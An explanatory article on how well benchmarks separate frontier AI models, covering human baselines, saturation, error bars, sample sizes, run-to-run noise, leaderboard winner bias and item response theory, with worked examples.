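# Benchmark discriminative power: whether a test separates frontier models, and what its gap to human scores means

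## What it means for a test to separate models, and to show a gap to people

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to score AI models. Most current benchmarks test language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They range from multiple-choice exams to jobs that would take a skilled person hours, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Because every model faces the same set, the scores can be used to compare models with each other and with people. These two comparisons are easy to confuse. A test on which every model does far worse than people may not separate strong models from weak ones, even though it looks hard.

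### From answers to a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. A grader, which may be a short program, a second model or a person, marks each answer right or wrong. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the model got right. Write *x*ᵢ = 1 for a right answer to item *i* and 0 for a wrong one, and a test of *n* items gives

accuracy = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*,

so 150 right answers out of 200 make 75%. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs. For that reason Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models, has them run several attempts at each item. Each *x*ᵢ can then stand for the share of attempts that succeeded.

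*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things that the same score can be used to estimate. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact items in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a new sample of similar questions might reverse their order.

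Three reference points help interpret a score. The guessing floor is what random answers would earn, which is 25% with four options and close to zero when the model has to write out a number or a program. The ceiling is the highest score the test allows, which can be below 100%. If the official answers to 4 items in 100 are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will score about 96%. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items or a sample of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, explains that without a human baseline, nobody can say whether 10% is a strong performance or a poor one.

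Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the model's capabilities and risks, reports that the model scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Experts averaged 22.1%. Without that comparison, the model's score would look mediocre.

The human gap is the human baseline minus a stated model's score, in percentage points. For Mythos 5.1 on the virology test, it is 22.1 − 58, or about −36, which is negative because the model scored higher. The gap depends on whose scores set the baseline, so experts and undergraduates would give different gaps for the same model.

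### Telling models apart

Discriminative power is how reliably a benchmark's scores tell apart models that differ in the ability it tests. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on choosing benchmarks for model development, similarly says that a test should detect a true difference between a good model and a poor one, assuming there is one. Two equally able models should tie, so a tie between them is not a flaw in the test.

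Spread here means the highest score minus the lowest in a stated group of models. Noise is the part of a score difference that comes from the choice of questions or from run-to-run variation. A test's discriminative power depends on both. A six-point spread separates models well if noise is one point, but hardly at all if noise is eight points.

Discriminative power also depends on which models are compared. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports results on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. The two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The count of solved runs therefore fully separates the older model from the two newer ones, but doesn't distinguish the newer ones from each other.

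A figure for spread means little without a list of the models tested. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a "discriminability index" that is 0 when every model has the same score and approaches 1 when scores are far apart, and warns that the index depends on the set of models. Adding one weak model to a group with nearly equal scores raises the spread sharply without providing any new information about the others.

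This is why a test can stop separating frontier models, the most capable of the day, and still separate weaker ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes such a test as a coarse filter that no longer gives a reliable fine ordering. The benchmarks that developers choose to report are consistent with this. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on either. Several frontier models had already passed 90 on MMLU, which leaves little room for their scores to differ, although the same paper cautions that a developer may also omit a score because of cost or marketing.

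### Four invented tests

Suppose five models, A to E, take four made-up tests: Repairs (long software repairs), Trivia (obscure facts), Mazes (visual puzzles) and Sums (school arithmetic). None is multiple-choice, so guessing would score near zero. Noise can shift any score by up to three points. The human baselines come from professional programmers for Repairs and ordinary adults for the rest.

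| Test | A | B | C | D | E | Spread | Human baseline | Human gap of model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 12 | 21 | 33 | 44 | 55 | 43 | 92 | 37 |
| Trivia | 42 | 53 | 61 | 72 | 84 | 42 | 35 | −49 |
| Mazes | 31 | 29 | 32 | 30 | 31 | 3 | 90 | 59 |
| Sums | 96 | 97 | 95 | 97 | 96 | 2 | 94 | −2 |

Repairs ranks all five models because the gap between each model and the next is larger than the noise. A firm that wants software repaired should pick E but keep its programmers, because E fails on nearly half the jobs and the programmers fail on one in twelve. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, is a real test with similarly stable rankings and room for higher scores. Each general-purpose model solved less than 39% of its problems, yet when the researchers redrew the problem set 10,000 times, GPT-6 Astra came first among five such models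 in 97% of the draws.

Every model outscores the people on Trivia, yet the test ranks the models just as well as Repairs does. Human level is a reference point that someone chose on the scale, and the scale is the same above and below it.

Mazes has the largest human gap in the table and almost no discriminative power. C's one-point lead over A is noise. A user can conclude that all five models are much worse at these puzzles than ordinary adults, which may be worth knowing, but not which model to choose. The cause of the gap is also unclear. All five models may lack the same skill, or the test may be faulty, for example because its instructions leave out something the grader checks. Anthropic advises developers that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than the model is incapable. If Mazes had offered four options per item, random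 guessing would score about 25, so models scoring around 31 might be doing little more than guessing.

The Sums results are no evidence that any of the five models is better than another, so a user can choose among them by price. None of the models is clearly better or worse than the people on this test.

The spread in the last columns is calculated only from the models' scores, while a model's human gap depends on its own score and the people's score. If students who score 60 on Repairs replaced the programmers, every human gap on that test would shrink by 32 points, but the spread would stay at 43. The two quantities are still linked in one way. People cannot score above the ceiling either, so a large human gap proves that the model is well below it. A large gap therefore rules out a test whose top models have reached the ceiling, but it does not rule out a test like Mazes.

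### Saturation, stagnation and two readings of a full score

The standard names for the last two rows come from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark allows. It has stagnated when its top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level. Sums is saturated and Mazes has stagnated. A stagnated test may recover its discriminative power if a new kind of model scores well above the others, but a saturated test has no room for that. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, reliable estimates of the ceiling and of the noise are rare. Their numerical index of saturation, computed from score tables, can be high in both cases.

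*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) instead counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% accuracy. By that rule Trivia is saturated, because model E scores 84, even though the test separates all five models. Definitions based on reaching human level would also count Trivia as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues reject such definitions because a test can still separate models after they reach human level, and because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent. Reaching 80% or human level may be a good milestone of progress, but it is a poor guide to whether a test still separates models.

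Even in the strict sense, saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores clustered at the ceiling may mean that the models have mastered the task, and people who need only that task done don't need a harder test. A saturated test can also still catch regressions. Anthropic moves tasks that its agents have mastered into a suite that it runs continuously, where a falling score signals that a change has broken something.

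The other reading is that the test can no longer measure the differences between models. Suppose that every model gets 95 of 100 items right and that 3 of the remaining 5 have wrong official answers. Only two items are left to tell the models apart, so the next model can gain at most two points, however much better it is. Anthropic cites the code-review company Qodo, which was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests required code in a single attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built new tests that showed the progress much more clearly.

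The scores alone cannot show which of the two readings is right, because the row for Sums would look the same either way. A harder test of the same subject helps. Two models from the Qwen family score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older benchmark in materials science, but *FrontierMat* puts them 18.7 points apart. Their near-tie on MaScQA was therefore no evidence that they would be equally useful in a materials laboratory. MaScQA may still have worked as intended, since research problems may require skills it wasn't designed to test, and both models may have mastered the skills it was designed to test.

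### Who relies on the distinction

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of draft guidance, lists developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI as the main users of such tests, and includes procurement staff among those who read the results. Discriminative power matters most to people choosing between models, and the choice of tests can change how far apart the models appear. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a composite index, rebuilt the index in October 2026, removing saturated questions from one component and adding a hard subset of another. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it) went from 3 points to 12. A firm deciding whether a closed model is worth its price would see a much stronger case for it at 12 points than at 3.

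A saturated test can still separate new models from old ones but fail to show evaluators and regulators whether a capability has changed enough to matter. Anthropic put a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training into a simulated social-media environment and told it to run political influence campaigns. The model was plainly ahead of three earlier Claude models, earning 29.5 points out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, against 24.0 and 26.0 for the best of the three. But Anthropic had to determine whether the model had crossed a risk threshold in the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European rules. With scores so close to the maximum, the test could no longer distinguish capability levels on either side of that threshold. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" for this reason and because the campaign's targets were simulated users, who may not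 react as real people would.

The virology test has a different limit. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored 58%, 59% and 55% on it, all far above the expert average and far below 100%. But the order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 changes with the test software, since Opus 5 led by 59% to 56% on an earlier version. An evaluator can be confident that these models beat the experts on such questions, but can't tell from the test whether the newest model knows more virology than the last.

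Tests of AI research skill are saturating quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic reports that recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated tests of research skill, and it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated. It now bases that judgement mainly on how the model performs in the daily work of its own researchers.

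## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

The noise was stated for the four invented tests, but for a real test it has to be calculated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual way to do this for language models, using methods long used in other sciences. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the calculation estimates how much scores would vary between draws.

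### The error in a score and in a lead

Suppose a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right. The standard error of its score is

standard error = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

This is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. Halving it takes four times as many questions, because *n* sits under a square root. If a second model scores *t* on a separate set of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

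√( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *t*(1 − *t*)/*n* ).

Take model X at 90% and model Y at 88% on 198 questions, a test length from one of Miller's examples. The two scores have standard errors of 2.1 and 2.3 points, and their difference has one of 3.1 points. X's two-point lead is therefore only about 0.64 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a lead statistically significant from 1.96 standard errors upwards, because two equally able models would end up that far apart by luck only 5% of the time. For a two-point lead to get there, the test needs

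*n* = (1.96 / 0.02)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 1,880 questions,

more than nine times as many as it has.

### Comparing the models question by question

That calculation ignores something useful. X and Y normally answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. An unlucky draw of hard questions then lowers both scores, and much of the bad luck cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two models on each question and works out the standard error from those differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance of these differences in a convenient form:

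variance per question = disagreement rate − (difference in scores)².

The disagreement rate is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If X and Y disagree on 6% of questions, the variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, compared with 0.1956 under the unpaired formula. The number of questions needed falls in proportion, from about 1,880 to about 570.

Of the original 198 questions, 6% is about 12. X wins eight of these and Y wins four. The other 186 don't help to rank the two models. A fair coin tossed 12 times splits eight to four or more unevenly about 39% of the time, so X's lead is still not unusual.

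Pairing helps more when the models tend to miss the same questions. If X and Y made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 19.6% of questions and pairing would not help. The table applies the formula to a two-point lead at several disagreement rates. Its last column gives the longer test length needed for a reliable comparison.

| Questions on which X and Y disagree | Questions to reach 1.96 standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
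|---|---|---|
| 19.6% (independent mistakes) | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% | 960 | 1,950 |
| 6% | 570 | 1,170 |
| 3% | 280 | 580 |
| 2% (Y never beats X) | 190 | 380 |

The 6% is a little low. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the variance of the paired difference is close to *s*(1 − *s*), the variance of a single model's answers. At 90% accuracy, this implies that two models disagree on about 9% of questions, so a typical pair would need about 860 questions. Pairing also requires each model's result on every question, which published score tables don't include.

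### The chance of missing a real lead

The 1.96 threshold protects against mistaking luck for a lead, but a test that uses it can still often miss a real lead. If X really is two points better and the test has 570 questions, the measured lead will fall below two points, and so miss the threshold, about half of the time.

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and 80% is a common target. In Miller's sample-size formula, this means replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of questions. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference with a variance of 1/9 per question takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000.

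Many tests of frontier models are much smaller. The widely used SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug-fixing tasks, FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 command-line tasks. Wang accepts that the first surprising success on a very hard task needs no large sample, since nobody would ask a model that had solved a famous open problem to do it again. But once several models each solve some of the tasks, the usual statistics apply.

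### Where the normal approximation breaks down

The last row of the table looks too optimistic. With 2% disagreement on 190 questions, the models would differ on about four, each time in X's favour. Four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, well above the 5% that the threshold is supposed to guarantee. The formulas assume that averages follow a normal distribution, and four disagreements are far too few for that.

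Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this objection to Miller's method in general in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the normal curve for large samples.) They simulated tests with known model accuracies and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal-curve interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The method also fails badly for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

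For a single score, they recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, both intervals have a lower limit of about 84%. To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that allows for the correlation between the models' answers.

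Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. When they tried other distributions, it still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. But the correction matters much more for a test of 20 questions than for one of 200. If X gets 178 of 198 questions right, the normal interval runs from 85.7% to 94.1% and the Wilson interval from 84.9% to 93.4%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions. Their objection is serious for small specialist tests, but it doesn't help confirm a two-point lead on 198 questions.

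### Different answers on different runs

A model can also get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in coding agents, which are models working through software that lets them read files and run commands. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in 12 setups, with ten runs per setup and 60,000 attempts in all. Within a setup, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

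One of those models, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in one setup, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If two agents each vary by that much, the difference between their scores on a single run each has a standard error of about 1.6 points from run-to-run variation alone. A lead of less than three points could be luck, even on those exact 500 tasks.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, didn't eliminate the variation between runs here. Scores still had standard deviations of up to 1.8 points, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already advised against this setting on theoretical grounds. A model that gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would, at temperature zero, always get the first right and the second wrong. The randomness between runs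 would become extra variation between questions, which rerunning the test can't remove.

Running the test several times and averaging the scores is safer. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that averaging two runs cuts the variance of a score by a third, and averaging six cuts it by five ninths. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from which questions are in the test.

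Averaging over repeated runs helps more when the comparison is paired. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions but none of the run-to-run noise, because each model's runs vary independently. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of what remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

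An averaged score may still not measure what a user cares about. In an example from Wang, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. The second is clearly better if each answers once, but a user who asks each question many times and takes the majority answer would get nearly everything right with either model.

Rerunning the test is enough for a claim about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, but a claim about generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which questions were selected. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in their full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They fit a statistical model to the individual answers to separate these sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is.

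### Questions that come in groups

We learn less about a model from ten versions of one problem than from ten unrelated problems. The standard correction multiplies the variance of a score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group of related questions and *ρ* runs from 0, when results within a group are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. When Miller checked the effect on Anthropic's models, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

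*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates many versions of it. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, calculated as if the problems were unrelated, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimates *ρ* at 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

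These figures come from one small model and concern single scores. A paired comparison would probably be affected less, because two models tend to struggle with the same templates. The effect is also much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. There, 40 tasks from two projects give about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A test built from very few sources can't show how large this error is, because it contains almost no variation between sources. Qiu instead estimates *ρ* from earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict the effect for a typical later one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

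A grader that is itself a language model can also be a shared source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that the usual error bars leave out the effect of choosing one judge model or prompt wording over another. Adding questions makes this worse, because the error bar narrows around the wrong value while the judge's bias stays the same size.

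### Why the top score is usually too high

So far the two models being compared were chosen in advance. The winner on a leaderboard is chosen by its score, which favours models that were lucky. Suppose ten equally able models take a test on which each score has an independent standard error of two points. The highest score will be about three points too high on average, even though no individual model's score is biased.

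In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for 14 benchmarks. They redrew the tasks thousands of times, re-ranked the models each time, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full test. The top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, with the largest excess on a test of only 50 tasks. As a check, they picked winners on one half of each test and rescored them on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7, though they warn that it can overcorrect when the real differences are about as large as the noise.

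In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven rises may well have been real improvements, but rises that small are weak evidence of improvement. Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 of the 173 entries using 80% intervals for their ranks, or the top 29 using 99% intervals. Halving the 0.9-point overestimate would take about four times as many tasks.

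A developer can also exploit this kind of luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top rating by about 100 points. In experiments on the site itself, gains appeared even when the versions were identical.

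The same bias arises when researchers combine models. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks to estimate how well a user could do by sending each question to the model best suited to it. The obvious method is to pick the model with the highest average over its ten runs on each question. But some of those models scored highest by luck, so this method overstates accuracy by 1.2% on average, and by much more on one programming test, where it gives 53.6% instead of 49.1%. More runs shrink the bias, which in the simplest case is proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs. Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because in the paper's simulations the bias followed a simple curve only after about 50 runs.

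They mainly argue that ordinary scores are wrong in the other direction, because a single attempt by one model understates what several models could achieve together. After correcting for luck, they find that perfect routing would make 54% fewer errors than each benchmark's best model. With ten attempts per model and a judge that always recognises a right answer, the reduction is 82%.

The 82% is much less informative, since such a judge would give even random guessing a high score. If 21 models each guessed once at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. Fowler and colleagues report a perfect score on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, when each model gets a single attempt, but that score is very little evidence of ability.

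### A certain difference can still be a false one

All of these calculations assume that additional questions would be of the same kind and graded in the same way, so the new questions would share any faults in the existing ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another bug-fixing test, are broken. Suppose that X's two-point lead over Y came entirely from tasks whose graders reject some correct solutions, and that X happens to write code in the style those graders accept. With 5,000 tasks of the same kind, the lead would be statistically significant even though X was no better than Y at fixing bugs.

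## What each question contributes: item response studies

When models X and Y took the same 198 questions, only the 12 on which they disagreed helped to rank them. The same count works for any number of models. If *k* of *m* models answer an item correctly, the item separates

*k*(*m* − *k*)

pairs of models, because every model that succeeded differs from every model that failed. Twelve models form 66 pairs. An item that six of them solve separates 36 pairs, and one that eleven solve separates 11. An item that all twelve solve separates none, and neither does an item that defeats them all.

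*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) counted pairs this way for twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a test of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation.

| Models that solved the item | Items | Pairs separated by each item | Share of all separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, or none | 148 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 or 1 | 72 | 11 | 13% |
| 10, 3 or 2 | 52 | 20 to 27 | 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 | 69% |

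All twelve models solved 143 items and none solved another 5, so these 148 items did not separate any of the models. The other 258 each separated at least some of them, and a third of the test accounts for more than two thirds of the separation. Deleting the 148 items would not change the order of the models or the difference in correct answers between any two of them, but it would widen the spread of scores from about 15 points to about 23. This is a good reason to distrust a wide spread on a test whose makers have removed the easy items.

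The average pair of models disagreed on 93 of the 406 items. By the paired formula, the scores of such a pair must differ by about 4.6 points for the difference to be significant, and no two adjacent models in Pall's ranking are that far apart.

These counts depend on the grading program, which compares each answer with a reference text. When Pall had another model judge the same answers, it accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek-R1-Distill answers that the program had marked wrong. Some of the 258 items therefore separate models by how they format an answer. A pair count also ignores which model in each pair did better. An item that the six weakest models solve and the six strongest miss is a poor item, but it separates 36 pairs, as many as an item with the opposite result.

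### The item response formula

Item response theory deals with direction by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the characteristics of each item from the same table of answers. Psychologists developed it for human exams. The version with three parameters per item, which Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied to language models, gives the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers an item correctly as

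*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model's chance of success is halfway between the guessing level and certainty.
- *a* is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point.
- *c* is its guessing parameter, the chance of success that even a very weak model has.

A program searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually scale it to have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also describes two simpler versions of the model. One omits guessing, and the other, the Rasch model, omits guessing and gives every item the same discrimination.

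Estimating difficulty from models' answers is useful because expert labels can be a poor guide to which items models find hard. Pall's annotator labeled items easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. The guessing level on yes-or-no items can also be well above 50%. Pall's test includes 62 such items about whether two passages contradict each other. The right answer is "No" for 53 of them, so a model that always answers "No" gets 85%.

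For example, a strong model Q with an ability of 1.5 attempts a four-option item with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.25. The exponent is −2 × (1.5 − 1) = −1, the fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73, and Q's chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%. The table adds a slightly less able model P, a weak model, and two more items that differ only in difficulty.

| Item | Weak model (*θ* = −1) | Strong model P (*θ* = 1) | Strong model Q (*θ* = 1.5) | Q's lead over P |
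|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −1) | 62.5% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.8 points |
| Well matched (*b* = 1) | 26.3% | 62.5% | 79.8% | 17.3 points |
| Very hard (*b* = 4) | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.5% | 0.3 points |

The easy item separates the weak model from both strong ones but barely separates P from Q. The very hard item doesn't separate any of the models, since all three are mostly guessing. All three items still have the same discrimination, because that parameter measures only how steep the curve is at its steepest point, which can be at an ability level where there are no models of interest.

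### Why items inform most near their own difficulty

The usual measure of what an item contributes is its Fisher information. Without guessing, this is

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*).

The product *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is one half, which happens when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty. An item that a model is almost certain to get right provides little information, because a right answer hardly changes the estimate of the model's ability. Guessing lowers the information and moves its peak slightly above the item's difficulty, because a right answer may be luck.

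The standard error of an ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so we can also use the formula to calculate how long a test needs to be. Without guessing, putting P and Q 1.96 standard errors apart would take about 35 items like the well-matched one, or about 800 of the easy ones.

Both figures assume that a model's answers to different items are related only through its ability. Questions made from the same template, for example, violate this assumption. *Enough is enough*, a post on the diminishing returns to adding questions, points out that real benchmark data violate it, and so scales down the total information.

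### Headroom in 29 datasets

Vania and colleagues used item response theory to study which tests could still separate the strongest models of their day. They took 29 English datasets, mostly for reading and common sense, and 18 models of the BERT and RoBERTa generation, which are tiny by current standards. They trained each model on each dataset's training questions and recorded its answers at five stages, which gave 90 sets of answers for each dataset. They deliberately included weak and half-trained models because item response theory can fit poorly when it is applied only to strong models' answers.

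Their measure, "locally estimated headroom", is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model. If Q were the best model in the invented example, the slope would be 0.29 for the well-matched item and 0.01 for each of the other two. An item can therefore have low headroom because it is much too easy or much too hard for the best model.

Vania and colleagues compared datasets by the item at the 75th percentile of headroom in each. Quoref (reading questions that require working out who or what a phrase refers to), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and MC-TACO (common sense about time) ranked highest. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank, which all test whether one statement follows from another, had little headroom left, and the researchers call them saturated. The result depended little on the strongest models. When they refitted the curves without the top four, the headroom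 values of the 29 datasets correlated at 0.955 with the original ones.

A dataset full of hard items did not always separate strong models from weak ones. A high estimated difficulty also did not always mean that an item needed more thought. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the correct answer to all 20 of the hardest items was "no", the rarer answer, while 19 of the 20 easiest had the answer "yes". The models may simply have favoured the more common answer. MC-TACO, one of the three datasets with the most headroom, had a similar pattern. Vania and colleagues note that they did not check whether any dataset tests the skill it is supposed to test.

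### Headroom and the human gap

Vania and colleagues had human scores for 22 of the datasets. On these, they compared headroom with the gap between the human score and that of one strong model, RoBERTa. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in the gap account for about 4% (0.21²) of the variation in headroom.

A dataset's gap to human scores is only loosely linked to its headroom. RoBERTa trailed people most on WSC, a set of pronoun puzzles, with a gap of 21.2 points, but WSC was not among the three datasets with the most headroom. Quoref and CommonsenseQA both had gaps of 14.3 points, but only Quoref was in the top three. The two measures do agree at the low end, where MNLI and CommitmentBank had gaps of 2.3 and 5.3 points.

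There is no reason to expect a close match. A dataset of items like the very hard one above would have a huge human gap (if people could solve them) and almost no headroom, much like the invented test Mazes.

The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.21 across 22 datasets runs from about −0.23 to 0.58. The data are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one, but they are evidence against a strong one, since even at 0.58 the human gap would account for only a third of the variation in headroom.

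That interval is calculated as if the datasets were a random sample, but Vania and colleagues looked for ones that models had plausibly not yet solved. Narrowing the range like this tends to weaken a correlation, as do errors in the scores. The human scores come from separate studies, and the test sets for WSC and CommitmentBank had only 52 and 28 items. The true relationship may well be stronger than 0.21.

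The 90 sets of answers come from only 18 models, 12 of which are small variants of RoBERTa. Unlike current chatbots, these models trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset before taking the test. The figure of 0.21 therefore should not be applied to frontier models in 2026. The results still support the more modest conclusion that a large human gap is a poor substitute for checking directly whether a test separates models.

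### Choosing items by their parameters

Benchmarks also lose headroom over time. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to 12 later models and 11 benchmarks with a total of 41,871 items. HellaSwag, a leader in 2021, ranked eighth. GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, had the most headroom, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had the least. Few items in any benchmark had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3.

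They then tried to build a shorter test that would rank the strong models better than all 41,871 items did. They measured how well each selection's ranking of the strong models agreed with rankings based on people's votes, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship. The full pool scored 0.24. The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination scored only 0.38. The curves of these items are steep between the weak models and the strong ones, so the strong models got almost identical scores. The 1,000 items with the most Fisher information scored 0.90.

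The evidence for this gain is limited. The reported values imply a comparison of only seven models, or 21 pairs. Scores on the full pool matched the voters' ordering for 13 pairs, and scores on the selected items matched it for 20. The same models' answers were also used to choose the items. Popularity with voters isn't quite the ability that a science or mathematics test is meant to measure.

A test can also choose different items for each model, as some computer-based exams do for people. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated item parameters for six benchmarks from the published results of 102 models. Its method gives a new model one item, updates the estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate. A right answer leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.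 The model's score is its final ability estimate.

The study tested this on six open models, using 61 to 94 versions of each from different points in its training. To check the scores, it compared each version's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another benchmark that tests the same skill. The table gives the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
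|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, scored by estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, scored by estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

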